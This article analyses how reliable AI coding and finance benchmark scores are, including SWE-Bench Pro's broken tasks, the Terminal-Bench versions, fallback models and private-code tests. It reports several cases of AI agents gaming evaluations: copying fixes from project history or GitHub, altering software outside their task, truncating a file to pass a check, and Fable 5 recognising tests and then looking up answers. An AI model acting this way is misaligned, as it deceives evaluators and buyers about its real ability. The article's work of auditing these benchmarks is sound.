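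If 30% of the tasks are broken, the noise ceiling, or the highest score that reflects real ability, is about 70%. A model that scores higher must be passing some broken tasks. This is easy when a task's tests have low coverage, because a model can pass them with good or bad work. Such tasks count as broken, but only the other kinds of fault lower the highest score a model can get.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough calculation of how far low-coverage tests could lift a score:

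| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly through low coverage | About 30 | About 69 |
| Score from passing every sound task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Score from also passing every low-coverage task | About 77% | About 75% |

Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists developers' own scores on Pro and gives 80.0% for Fable 5. (Tech Jack Solutions gives 80.3%, a difference of about two tasks.) To score about 80%, even if it passed every sound task and every low-coverage task, Fable 5 would also have to pass between 24 and 34 tasks whose tests or prompts work against a correct solution. According to Morph, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% in September, which would require passing about 100 such tasks. Low coverage therefore can't fully explain these scores. Memorisation, good guesses and mistakes by the auditors may also have contributed.

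Lenient tests may be more common than OpenAI's audit implies. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, including Verified and Pro. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements in the prompt that the model might have missed and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the gold patch passed it, the model's patch failed it and another agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of these attempts failed, which lowered the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

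That method can only lower scores, because it doesn't look for correct work that the original tests rejected. It also relies on a language model to decide what a prompt requires. Still, each failure comes with a test that anyone can run, which is better evidence than an opinion about the code.

### What is left of Anthropic's lead

In June, Anthropic reported a score of 80.0% for Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, alongside OpenAI's own figure of 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The gap of about 157 tasks is far too large to be due to chance by the usual statistical formula, but broken tasks could have widened or narrowed it.

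If both models passed the same number of the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, the whole gap comes from the 482 sound tasks, and Fable 5's real lead is almost 33 points. If Fable 5 instead passed 157 more of the broken tasks than GPT-5.5 did, the two models were equally good on the sound ones. Anyone with OpenAI's labels and both models' results for each task could check which case is closer to the truth. However, Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish the labels, although it had published all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024.

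OpenAI also had a motive to withdraw its support for the benchmark, because a competitor had taken a large lead on it a month earlier. But OpenAI's estimate looks about right, since others found much the same faults. An earlier outside audit of the whole public set concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts come to 23% and 25% if we leave out the low-coverage tasks, which models can solve. The Terminal-Bench team also found tests in Pro that require particular labels and log messages the instructions never specify.

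Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit appeared. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the first version of the index, in May, included a hard subset of Pro and that the next version, in June, did not. The Decoder reports that the subset was dropped because some models had copied the solution from the project's history of changes, which came with the task.

Artificial Analysis replaced the SWE-Bench Pro subset with DeepSWE, a test by the data company Datacurve, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on the Pro subset, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. With DeepSWE, its index score rose from 65 to 76, one point behind Fable 5 in Claude Code. DeepSWE also has faults. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make one compressed file smaller than another. The model cut off the end of the file, which passed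 the test but left a file nobody could open.

Copying could greatly affect comparisons between companies. According to Morph, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied fixes from the project history on more than 12% of the Pro tasks it reviewed, but it did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Datacurve was promoting a rival test at the time, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also found the flaw.

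CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes runs that hid the project history, blocked GitHub and used one simple harness, Terminus-2, for every model. Scale Labs has also tested several of these models in harnesses of its own choosing:

| Model | Developer's score | CAIS | Scale Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
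| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | 45.9% |

CAIS's results give little evidence that Anthropic's published scores depended on copying. With copying largely blocked, Opus 4.5 matched its published score and Opus 4.6 beat it. GPT-5.4's score fell by 7 points but regained 4 when CAIS ran the model in Codex, so most of the drop came from the harness.

The table also shows that a common harness doesn't always settle which model is better. CAIS and Scale Labs each used the same conditions for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6 points at CAIS and trails by 7 at Scale Labs. Neither comparison includes Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, so the 21-point lead still rests on each company's own run.

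### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI responded by fixing the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Some of the researchers work at Reflection AI, which develops its own models.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 |
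| Tests that check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions that give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions that contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 changed tasks, or 66%, is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because almost half of the changes only affected the grading files. For example, some changes made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire collection, which sometimes ran out of memory. Missing or contradictory requirements affected 156 tasks, or 21%. That is close to the other estimates of how many tasks reject correct work, although some of the 156 were probably solvable before the repair.

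To check a rewritten instruction, Scale AI gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. It kept the new wording only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking reviewers whether a task looks fair. Scale AI mostly discarded tasks whose tests were at fault, and it didn't rewrite tests to match the instructions.

It also made cheating harder. During a test, the model can now connect only to the service that runs it. Before this change, one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up once Scale AI blocked the site, a loss of 114 tasks, or almost 16 points. Grading now takes place in a fresh copy of the environment because some agents had altered software outside the code they were supposed to fix.

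Scores on the repaired test are far higher. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Models with published scores on both versions give the clearest comparison. According to Morph's list, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the original Pro, and Sol scored 95.5% on V2. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 63.2% to 93.2%. Gains of about 30 points are roughly what we would expect if nearly a third of the old tasks had rejected correct solutions.

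On the original test, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved about 113 more tasks than Sol. Sol failed only 29 tasks on V2, so no model could beat it by more than 29 there. If Sol was equally capable in both runs, at least 84 of the 113 tasks must be ones that Scale AI discarded or that Sol could solve once the instructions or grading had changed. The same is probably true of much of Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, although Scale AI tested neither model on V2.

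On clearly specified work, Anthropic's Fable 5 was probably better, but by much less than its 21-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro. It led by about 9 points on Cursor's test, which neither company ran. Some of the larger gap on Pro may still reflect a useful ability, because real requests are often vague and a model that correctly guesses what a project's developers want saves them time. But a model could get the same score by memorising the answers.

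V2 has a bias that could favour the leading models. To find unfair tasks before the final test, Scale AI reviewed the failures of only two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, for cases where the task was to blame. The effect is probably small, since this step flagged only 39 more tasks as possibly unfair, and Kimi K3, whose failures Scale AI did not review, still came third with 97.5%.

A bigger limitation is that V2 was saturated almost as soon as it came out. Opus 5 failed about four tasks. Dan and colleagues argue that the test can still compare weaker or cheaper models, which is fair, as Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%. They also offer a hard subset of 51 tasks, on which Opus 5 scored 98.0% and Astra 90.2%, a difference of four tasks.

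### Publishing the audit with the score

Developers had noticed signs of memorisation well before the July audit. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's April note beside GPT-5.5's Pro score: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a similar footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. Both companies deserve credit for the warnings, but neither footnote shows how many points are in doubt.

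Ganhotra's proposed audit trail, described in an article accepted for publication by *Communications of the ACM*, would also include a second score on any cleaner subset of a benchmark. With that score for Pro, readers could have seen in June how much of Fable 5's lead remained on the sound tasks.

Labels for each task would be even more useful, because outsiders could then recalculate old results and challenge individual decisions. The public tasks in Verified and Pro were already available to everyone, which weakens the usual objection that labels would help developers train for the test. Scale AI has now come close to providing such labels, because both versions of Pro are public and anyone can compare them to see which tasks the company changed or removed.

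An audit does not have to take a great deal of work, either. Scale AI's 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task.

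## Terminal-Bench and the harder coding tests that followed

Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their tests fitted one developer's past solution. Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, reduces this problem by testing only the result. The agent works in a command line, where it types commands to run programs, install software and edit files. In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the agent must train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The model must be smaller than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of reviews.

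Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that each task has its own container, a time limit and a human-written solution. The tests check only the final state of the container, so the agent can use any method. The agent must pass every test to get credit, so a 151 MB classifier that exceeded a task's size limit would score zero, however accurate it was. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories. Software engineering is the largest category, with 26 tasks, and eight tasks involve security.

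### From version 2.0 to version 4.1

The first version of Terminal-Bench appeared in May 2025. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain that they replaced it that November because agents were improving and some tasks were unreliable. For example, a solution to the task of downloading a YouTube video could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, reports that leading models scored below 65%. After GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the top score reached 84.7%.

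On 6 May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the team built the test. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match the tests. For example, one task specified PostgreSQL code, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different database language. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, contributed to 11 of the repairs.

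The repairs changed the gaps between models as well as their scores. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows that GPT-5.4 in Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 18 points on version 2.0 but only 7 on version 2.1. In Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's harness, Opus 4.6 gained less than a point, so the faults seem to have hurt the model mainly in Claude Code.

Version 3.0 followed in July with 74 new tasks. In its call for contributions, the Terminal-Bench team aimed for tasks of which the best models would solve at most 30%. It came close, as Terminal-Bench reports 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had scored 83.8% on version 2.1, but the 50-point fall reflects how the team chose the tasks and doesn't measure how much real work the model fails at. The new tasks did separate models better, with Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 growing from 4.9 points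 to 12.7.

In version 4.0, released in August, the Terminal-Bench team added no tasks and removed eight: two that every recent model solved on all five attempts, two that models refused, two with public solutions and two with unresolved faults. It also fixed 19 others and set an eight-hour time limit for every task. The team raises the first digit of the version number whenever a change requires everyone to rerun the test.

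Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports a score of 44.5% for Fable 5, almost 11 points higher than on version 3.0. Removing eight tasks explains at most about 4 of those points. Fable 5 solved about 25 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0, so even if it had failed all eight, its score on the remaining 66 would be only 38%. The other 6 or 7 points must come from the repairs, the longer time limits, different run settings or chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was level with Fable 5 on version 3.0, gained only 3 points and was 7 points behind it on version 4.0.

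The top scores for each version rose as follows. The later scores for versions 2.1 and 4.0 come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* and *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, and the others come from the Terminal-Bench team and Snorkel AI, so part of each rise may reflect different test conditions.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Top score near release | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
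| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Below 65% | 84.7% |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 53.9% | 67.2% |

### Is version 4.0 already saturated?

On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated. The paper was written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that had launched a rival benchmark, GDPx, earlier that month. It linked to Artificial Analysis, whose top scores are 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The best model still fails about a third of the time, so the benchmark is far from saturated. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with corrected tests, and Snorkel AI lists a system called Copilot Fusion at 71.2% on it.

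Still, Kan and colleagues are partly right, because the top three models are 3 points apart on 66 tasks, which is too close to rank them. On Snorkel AI's table for version 4.0, which covers models released up to the end of September, the best model scored 64.8% and the fifth-best 57.9%. That gives 0.92 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, or "very high". But the top score has risen by about 13 points in three months, so the label Akhtar and colleagues would use, stagnation, doesn't fit well either. The test can't reliably show which of the leading models is best, but it can still show whether the next one is a clear improvement.

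The order at the top also depends on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first, but Snorkel AI ranks it third, at 60.9%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Snorkel AI gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol the same score, 58.2%, but the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. Astra's score is close to the 57.9% that OpenAI had reported.

### One model, several testers

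Anthropic's launch score for Fable 5 on version 2.1, 84.3% averaged over five attempts at each task, also held up fairly well in outside tests. The Terminal-Bench team, which runs and checks its leaderboard tests itself, measured 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of about 2 points. Vals AI got 80.5% in Terminus 2. Artificial Analysis (2026) used a different set of tasks, Terminal-Bench Hard, for its launch-day test, so its result isn't directly comparable.

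| Tester | Harness | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | 84.3% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Code or Codex | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminus 2 | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | Not listed | 57.3% |

The two outside results with Terminus 2 are almost identical, so the harness probably explains most of the 4-point difference from Anthropic's figure. Anthropic stopped using Terminus 2 because of timeouts, which were 2.7 times as common as in mini-SWE-agent at the second-highest effort setting.

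Fable 5's results range from 4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 to slightly behind it. They are consistent with the two models having roughly equal ability on this test, or with Fable 5 having a small advantage.

Naming the harness is not enough to explain a score. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the Terminal-Bench team got 83.4% and Vals AI got 57.3%. Vals AI's runs averaged less than three and a half minutes in Codex, compared with about seven in Terminus 2, so Codex may have run at a lower effort setting or stopped before it had finished. A buyer who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate how well the model works in OpenAI's own product.

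Testers also disagree about Fable 5.1, the September successor. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 91.4%, while Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0%. Both used maximum effort and let a fallback model answer when safety filters stopped Fable 5.1. Vals AI made three attempts at each task. If Artificial Analysis did too, the standard error of the gap due to variation between runs is at most about 3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a 6-point gap. Fable 5.1 narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis's tests but trailed it by 2 points in Vals AI's.

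### The effect of memory limits

Some of these differences may come from the computers that run the tests. The 2026 Anthropic study that found a 6-point difference between strict and unlimited resources began when the company noticed that its version 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

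The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system gave each container exactly that amount and shut it down as soon as it used more. The official leaderboard's system tolerates brief spikes. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six allocations, from strict limits to none at all. It reports these results for three of them:

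| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to system errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No significant change |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, system errors fell by only 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the model could now solve tasks that it couldn't solve with fewer resources.

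One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science software. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others do the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A looser limit lets both approaches work, so a tight one favours methods that use little memory.

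The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose bug fixes need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.5 points higher with five times the baseline memory. On Terminal-Bench, more memory also raised the scores of several Claude models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test models from other companies. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured this.

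An effect of up to 6 points is much larger than the 0.9-point lead Anthropic reported for Fable 5 over GPT-5.5, so the study weakens Anthropic's own marketing as much as other companies'. In June, Anthropic followed its own advice, allowed three times the recommended memory, and ran GPT-5.5 on the same system.

The Terminal-Bench team used the same approach to set the limits in version 4.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration, so an employee of one competitor helped set the conditions for all of them. I doubt this did much harm, since the limits are public and leading models now rarely run out of time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and SpaceX's AI division all give grants for the leaderboard runs, so no single company pays for them.

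### When a weaker model finishes the task

Fable 5's safety filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI. Anthropic found that they interrupted 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Only about 9% of the tasks are classified as security, so the filters must also have interrupted attempts at other kinds of tasks.

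Anthropic reported a score of 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model without some of the filters, which is 3.7 points higher than Fable 5's score. The filters stopped Fable 5 in about 93 of 445 attempts, and the difference in score amounts to about 16 successes. If the two configurations did equally well on the other attempts, the switch to Opus 4.8 lost about one in six of the interrupted ones.

The Vals AI results for Fable 5.1 make it possible to separate the two models' work. Vals AI's 85.02% corresponds to 227 successes in 267 attempts. A fallback model, Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, helped in 23 of the attempts. When Vals AI counted all of these as failures, the score fell to 79.03%, or 211 successes. So 16 of the 23 assisted attempts had succeeded. These numbers give three possible scores:

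| Successes and attempts | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 227 of 267 | 85.0% | How often a customer with fallback gets a correct result |
| 211 of 267 | 79.0% | How often Fable 5.1 succeeds without help |
| 211 of 244 | 86.5% | How often Fable 5.1 succeeds when the filters don't interrupt it |

For most buyers, 85.0% is the relevant number, because Anthropic's apps switch to another model automatically. Software developers who connect to the model directly have to turn this fallback on, and without it their score would probably be closer to 79.0%. Fable 5.1 is fourth in Vals AI's table with 85.0%, but it would tie for tenth with 79.0%.

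None of the three scores measures exactly what Fable 5.1 could do without filters. The 86.5% score leaves out the interrupted tasks, which may be harder or easier than average. Without filters, the score would have been between 79.0%, if Fable 5.1 had failed all 23 interrupted attempts, and 87.6%, if it had passed them all. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, since weaker models passed most of the interrupted tasks.

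Fallback matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. On SRE Bench, another test that Vals AI runs, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. If those tasks count as failures, Fable 5.1's score falls from 22.9% to 10.7%, so more than half of its successes involved a weaker model. The Vals Index, a broader average, falls by only 1 point under the same counting, and it could easily mislead a customer in an affected field.

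Evaluators handle this differently. Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as usual if a fallback model completes it, and gives zero if a refusal ends it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam published separate results for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and for all tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the first set and 22.0% of the second, while GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% and 24.0%. The article also notes that Claude Code records the switch to a fallback model in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers have to search for it.

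Another approach is to remove the tasks that cause refusals, as the Terminal-Bench team did with two tasks in version 4.0. The score then measures ability more cleanly, but it no longer reflects refusals that would affect customers who need that kind of work.

### Code that works and code that maintainers want

Terminal-Bench's tests don't check how well an agent's code fits into an existing project. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, which suggests that the omission is large. Cognition's FrontierCode tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change.

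Anthropic describes the June version as having 150 tasks. On its main subset, Fable 5 scored 46.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.5%. On a harder subset called Diamond, they scored 29.3%, 13.4% and 5.7% respectively. Cognition has since revised the test, so these figures aren't comparable with later ones. Artificial Analysis now runs version 2.0, which has 132 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. A patch that passes every blocking check gets between 70% and 100% of the credit, depending on how many lesser criteria it meets. Most of the score therefore depends on whether the patch would be acceptable.

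Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, a set of 100 tasks meant to resemble a senior engineer's work, gives two scores. A "basic solve" means that the code works. A "tasteful solve" also takes account of a judge's rating of the code and the design preferences in a rubric for each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that the order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 depends on which score one uses:

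| Test | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, each in its company's own harness | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic solve | 46.5% | 56.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful solve | 29.1% | 15.9% |
| FrontierCode, main subset | 46.3% | 25.5% |

GPT-5.5 produced working code more often than Fable 5 on Senior SWE-Bench, but only about 28% of its working solutions also counted as tasteful, compared with 63% of Fable 5's. Cognition and Snorkel AI built their tests separately and found a difference in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the difference in quality is real and less likely that one judge simply prefers Claude's style. The tasteful score should matter more to a company that will maintain the code for years than to someone who needs a script that runs once, who may reasonably prefer the model that produces working code more often.

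Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain, at 4 points on the 88 tasks that the leaderboard now counts by default. Snorkel AI now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. Snorkel AI is a data company and presumably benefits if labs believe they need harder, more carefully judged tasks, which is a reason to examine how it selects tasks but not to dismiss the results.

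### A model that recognises the test

Fable 5 also exposed a weakness in Senior SWE-Bench. Its tasks come from real open-source projects, and agents could use the internet because setting up software is part of the job. Snorkel AI looked for signs that agents knew they were being tested, such as remarks about hidden tests. Ehrenberg reports such signs in 49.0% of Fable 5's attempts, 16.7% of Opus 4.8's, 6.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 2.0% of GPT-5.5's.

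In one attempt, Fable 5 had to add a feature to the photo-management program Immich. It wrote that the task seemed to match an existing change in the project and that it would check whether it could look up the real code. Recognising a test isn't necessarily cheating, but in Snorkel AI's examples it often led the model to search for the answer.

The comparison between companies is rough because Snorkel AI could examine a model's reasoning only when it was available, so a model with hidden reasoning would show fewer signs. Fable 5's increase over Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence of a change, since both models come from Anthropic.

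Snorkel AI responded by limiting internet access to a list of sites that agents had used for legitimate reasons, such as downloading software packages. It also limited the default leaderboard to the 88 tasks on which no agent had successfully cheated. Excluding the other 12 tasks for every model is fairer than excluding them only for the model that was caught, but it shrinks a test that was already relatively small.

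The Terminal-Bench team still gives agents internet access. In version 3.0, it tells them not to look for solutions online, an instruction it describes as surprisingly effective, and runs the grading in a separate container so that agents can't tamper with it. On version 2.0, the team had found that one company, OpenBlock, stored encrypted solutions in its agent. Another, QuantFlow, had uploaded the tests with its agent, by accident according to the company. The team removed both entries. It now has an AI agent review every successful attempt and gives a score of zero if the solution was found online.

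### Longer projects and private code

Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode test agents on tasks they can finish in one session. FrontierSWE has 17 much larger engineering problems and gives agents 20 hours for each. One is to build a server that behaves like the database PostgreSQL but stores its data in the simpler SQLite. Since few agents would finish everything, the test measures how much of the required functionality works or how much faster a program has become.

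Anthropic reports average results of 2.12 for Fable 5, 3.26 for Opus 4.8 and 3.94 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. These appear to be average ranks. They show that Fable 5 usually came out ahead, but not how much better its programs were.

In June, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced Terminal-Bench Challenges, each a single project that would have taken a team of experts months. Success on one is impressive, but it can't show how often a model would succeed on others.

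Real-SWE uses code that has never been public, which is the most direct defence against memorised answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies that licensed their code to Specific Labs. In one, the agent must repair a billing system that has stopped charging tax. It has to work out which businesses set their own rate, which use an outside tax service and which customers are exempt. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent must report it without stopping the invoice. This kind of work depends on one company's rules, which a model can't learn from popular open-source projects.

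Specific Labs tested eight models, each in its own coding product or a compatible one, and ran every task eight times. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

Eight runs per task give a good estimate of how reliably a model solves these ten tasks, but ten tasks are too few to predict well how it would do on other private code. If the tasks range evenly from trivial to impossible for a given model, its score has a standard error of about 10 points. Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over Astra amounts to four more successful runs out of 80, and replacing a single task could reverse it.

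Some of the ranking also conflicts with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Sol scored 37.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 19.1%. Private business code may suit Gemini better, or the ten tasks may happen to favor it, and it would take many more tasks to tell which. Specific Labs has an interest in the first explanation because it has invested in licensing private code.

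## Finance: Vals AI, Hebbia and GDPx

Unlike Real-SWE, a finance test can use public documents, because many questions about a company's accounts are hard even when the accounts are available. The test's owner only needs to keep the questions private. Vals AI writes such questions and runs the test itself. Hebbia, which sells software to investment firms, tests models before adding them to its product. SemiAnalysis runs tasks written by companies that also sell training data to AI labs.

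### Vals AI's Finance Agent

Vals AI's Finance Agent tests AI models on the research that junior analysts do using the reports US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When the first version came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 48.3%, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. *Finance Agent v1.1* lists Claude Opus 4.7 first in May 2026 with 64.4%. Many of its 537 questions were look-ups, such as how many shares Netflix bought back in two quarters.

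Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* replaced the easy look-up questions in May. It has 927 questions, 450 of them in the private test. The model has two hours per question and six tools, including a search of SEC filings, a calculator and a source of share prices.

One sample question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate for 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer. US rules require insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan, and to refund customers if they spend less. Answering the question requires knowledge of this rule, and the model also had to find both annual reports and divide medical costs by premium revenue. It got 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025, so Centene was above the minimum in both years and came closer to a rebate in 2020. Dividing by premium and service revenue together would have given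 83.1% for 2020, which is below the 85% minimum and might have led the model to conclude that Centene owed a rebate.

The answer received full marks. The correct answer to this question is arguable, although Vals AI says that each question has only one. The rules apply to individual plans rather than to the company as a whole, and the model's response listed the liabilities Centene had recorded for such rebates, which were $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. An analyst who answered "yes" because of those liabilities might have scored zero despite having a good case.

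An answer can score zero because some of the checks on it are dealbreakers, which are facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must include. As with FrontierCode's blockers, an answer that fails one gets no credit. All other answers get a weighted score. Three models grade each answer, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so no single lab's model determines the score.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished first on version 2 with 65.4%. The best score in each category ranged from 84.8% for analysing earnings to 34.5% for building financial models. Scores on general tests predicted the ranking poorly. GPT-6 Astra came 34th of 81 models, scoring 53.5% at $6.82 per question, while the small Chinese model GLM 5.3 Flash scored almost 58% at 10 cents per question.

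a16z, the venture capital firm that led Vals AI's funding round, argues that private questions and a limited number of runs protect the test against contamination and gaming. They do make it hard to memorise answers or to try out dozens of variants. But Vals AI also licenses another 450 questions to interested parties, and it chose them to match the test in category and difficulty. A lab that buys them can practise on very similar material. That isn't cheating, but it could raise a model's score by more than its general ability in finance.

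### Accurate claims and changing versions

Labs' claims about Finance Agent agree closely with Vals AI's results. In February, Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) called Opus 4.6 state-of-the-art on the test, and Anthropic described Opus 4.7 the same way in April. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) put Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead in May, after the test had changed.

| Model | Version | Figure in a lab's announcement | Vals AI's figure |
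|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 at Vals AI | 60.7% (Anthropic) | 60.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 | 64.4% (OpenAI) | 64.37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 57.9% (Google DeepMind) | 57.86% |

The difference for Opus 4.6 is about two of the 337 private test questions in version 1.1. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from the tables in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, so a competitor published Anthropic's lead. Google's scores for five other models also match Vals AI's to the last digit shown, so Google evidently copied them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* later claimed another win over other frontier models on version 2. Vals AI's final table supports that claim too, since no other company's model scores higher, although Meta's Muse Spark Open is only 0.1 points behind.

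These leads were real results on the test at the time, but some disappeared on a new version. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 4.4 points on version 1.1 but trailed it by 0.3 points on version 2. The original lead was only about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so it may have been luck. Or Opus 4.7 may have been better at the look-ups that Vals AI removed.

The next revision, version 2.1, had a larger effect. Vals AI's *Vals Index* includes these scores:

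| Model | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 59.1% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% |

Google's Argon led Opus 5.5 by 6.8 points on version 2 but trails it by 0.1 points on version 2.1. Vals AI ran both tests, so a lab's marketing doesn't explain the difference. Argon's lead apparently depended on particular questions, grading rules or settings in version 2.

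Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. The top eight models, including the open-weights Inkling 2 Small, are within 2.4 points of each other. Vals AI's published error margins can make such gaps look more certain than they are. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model's score on version 2 as 51.51%, plus or minus 0.49. That margin covers variation between the three runs. The choice of 450 questions adds a standard error of up to about 2.4 points, by the formula for pass rates.

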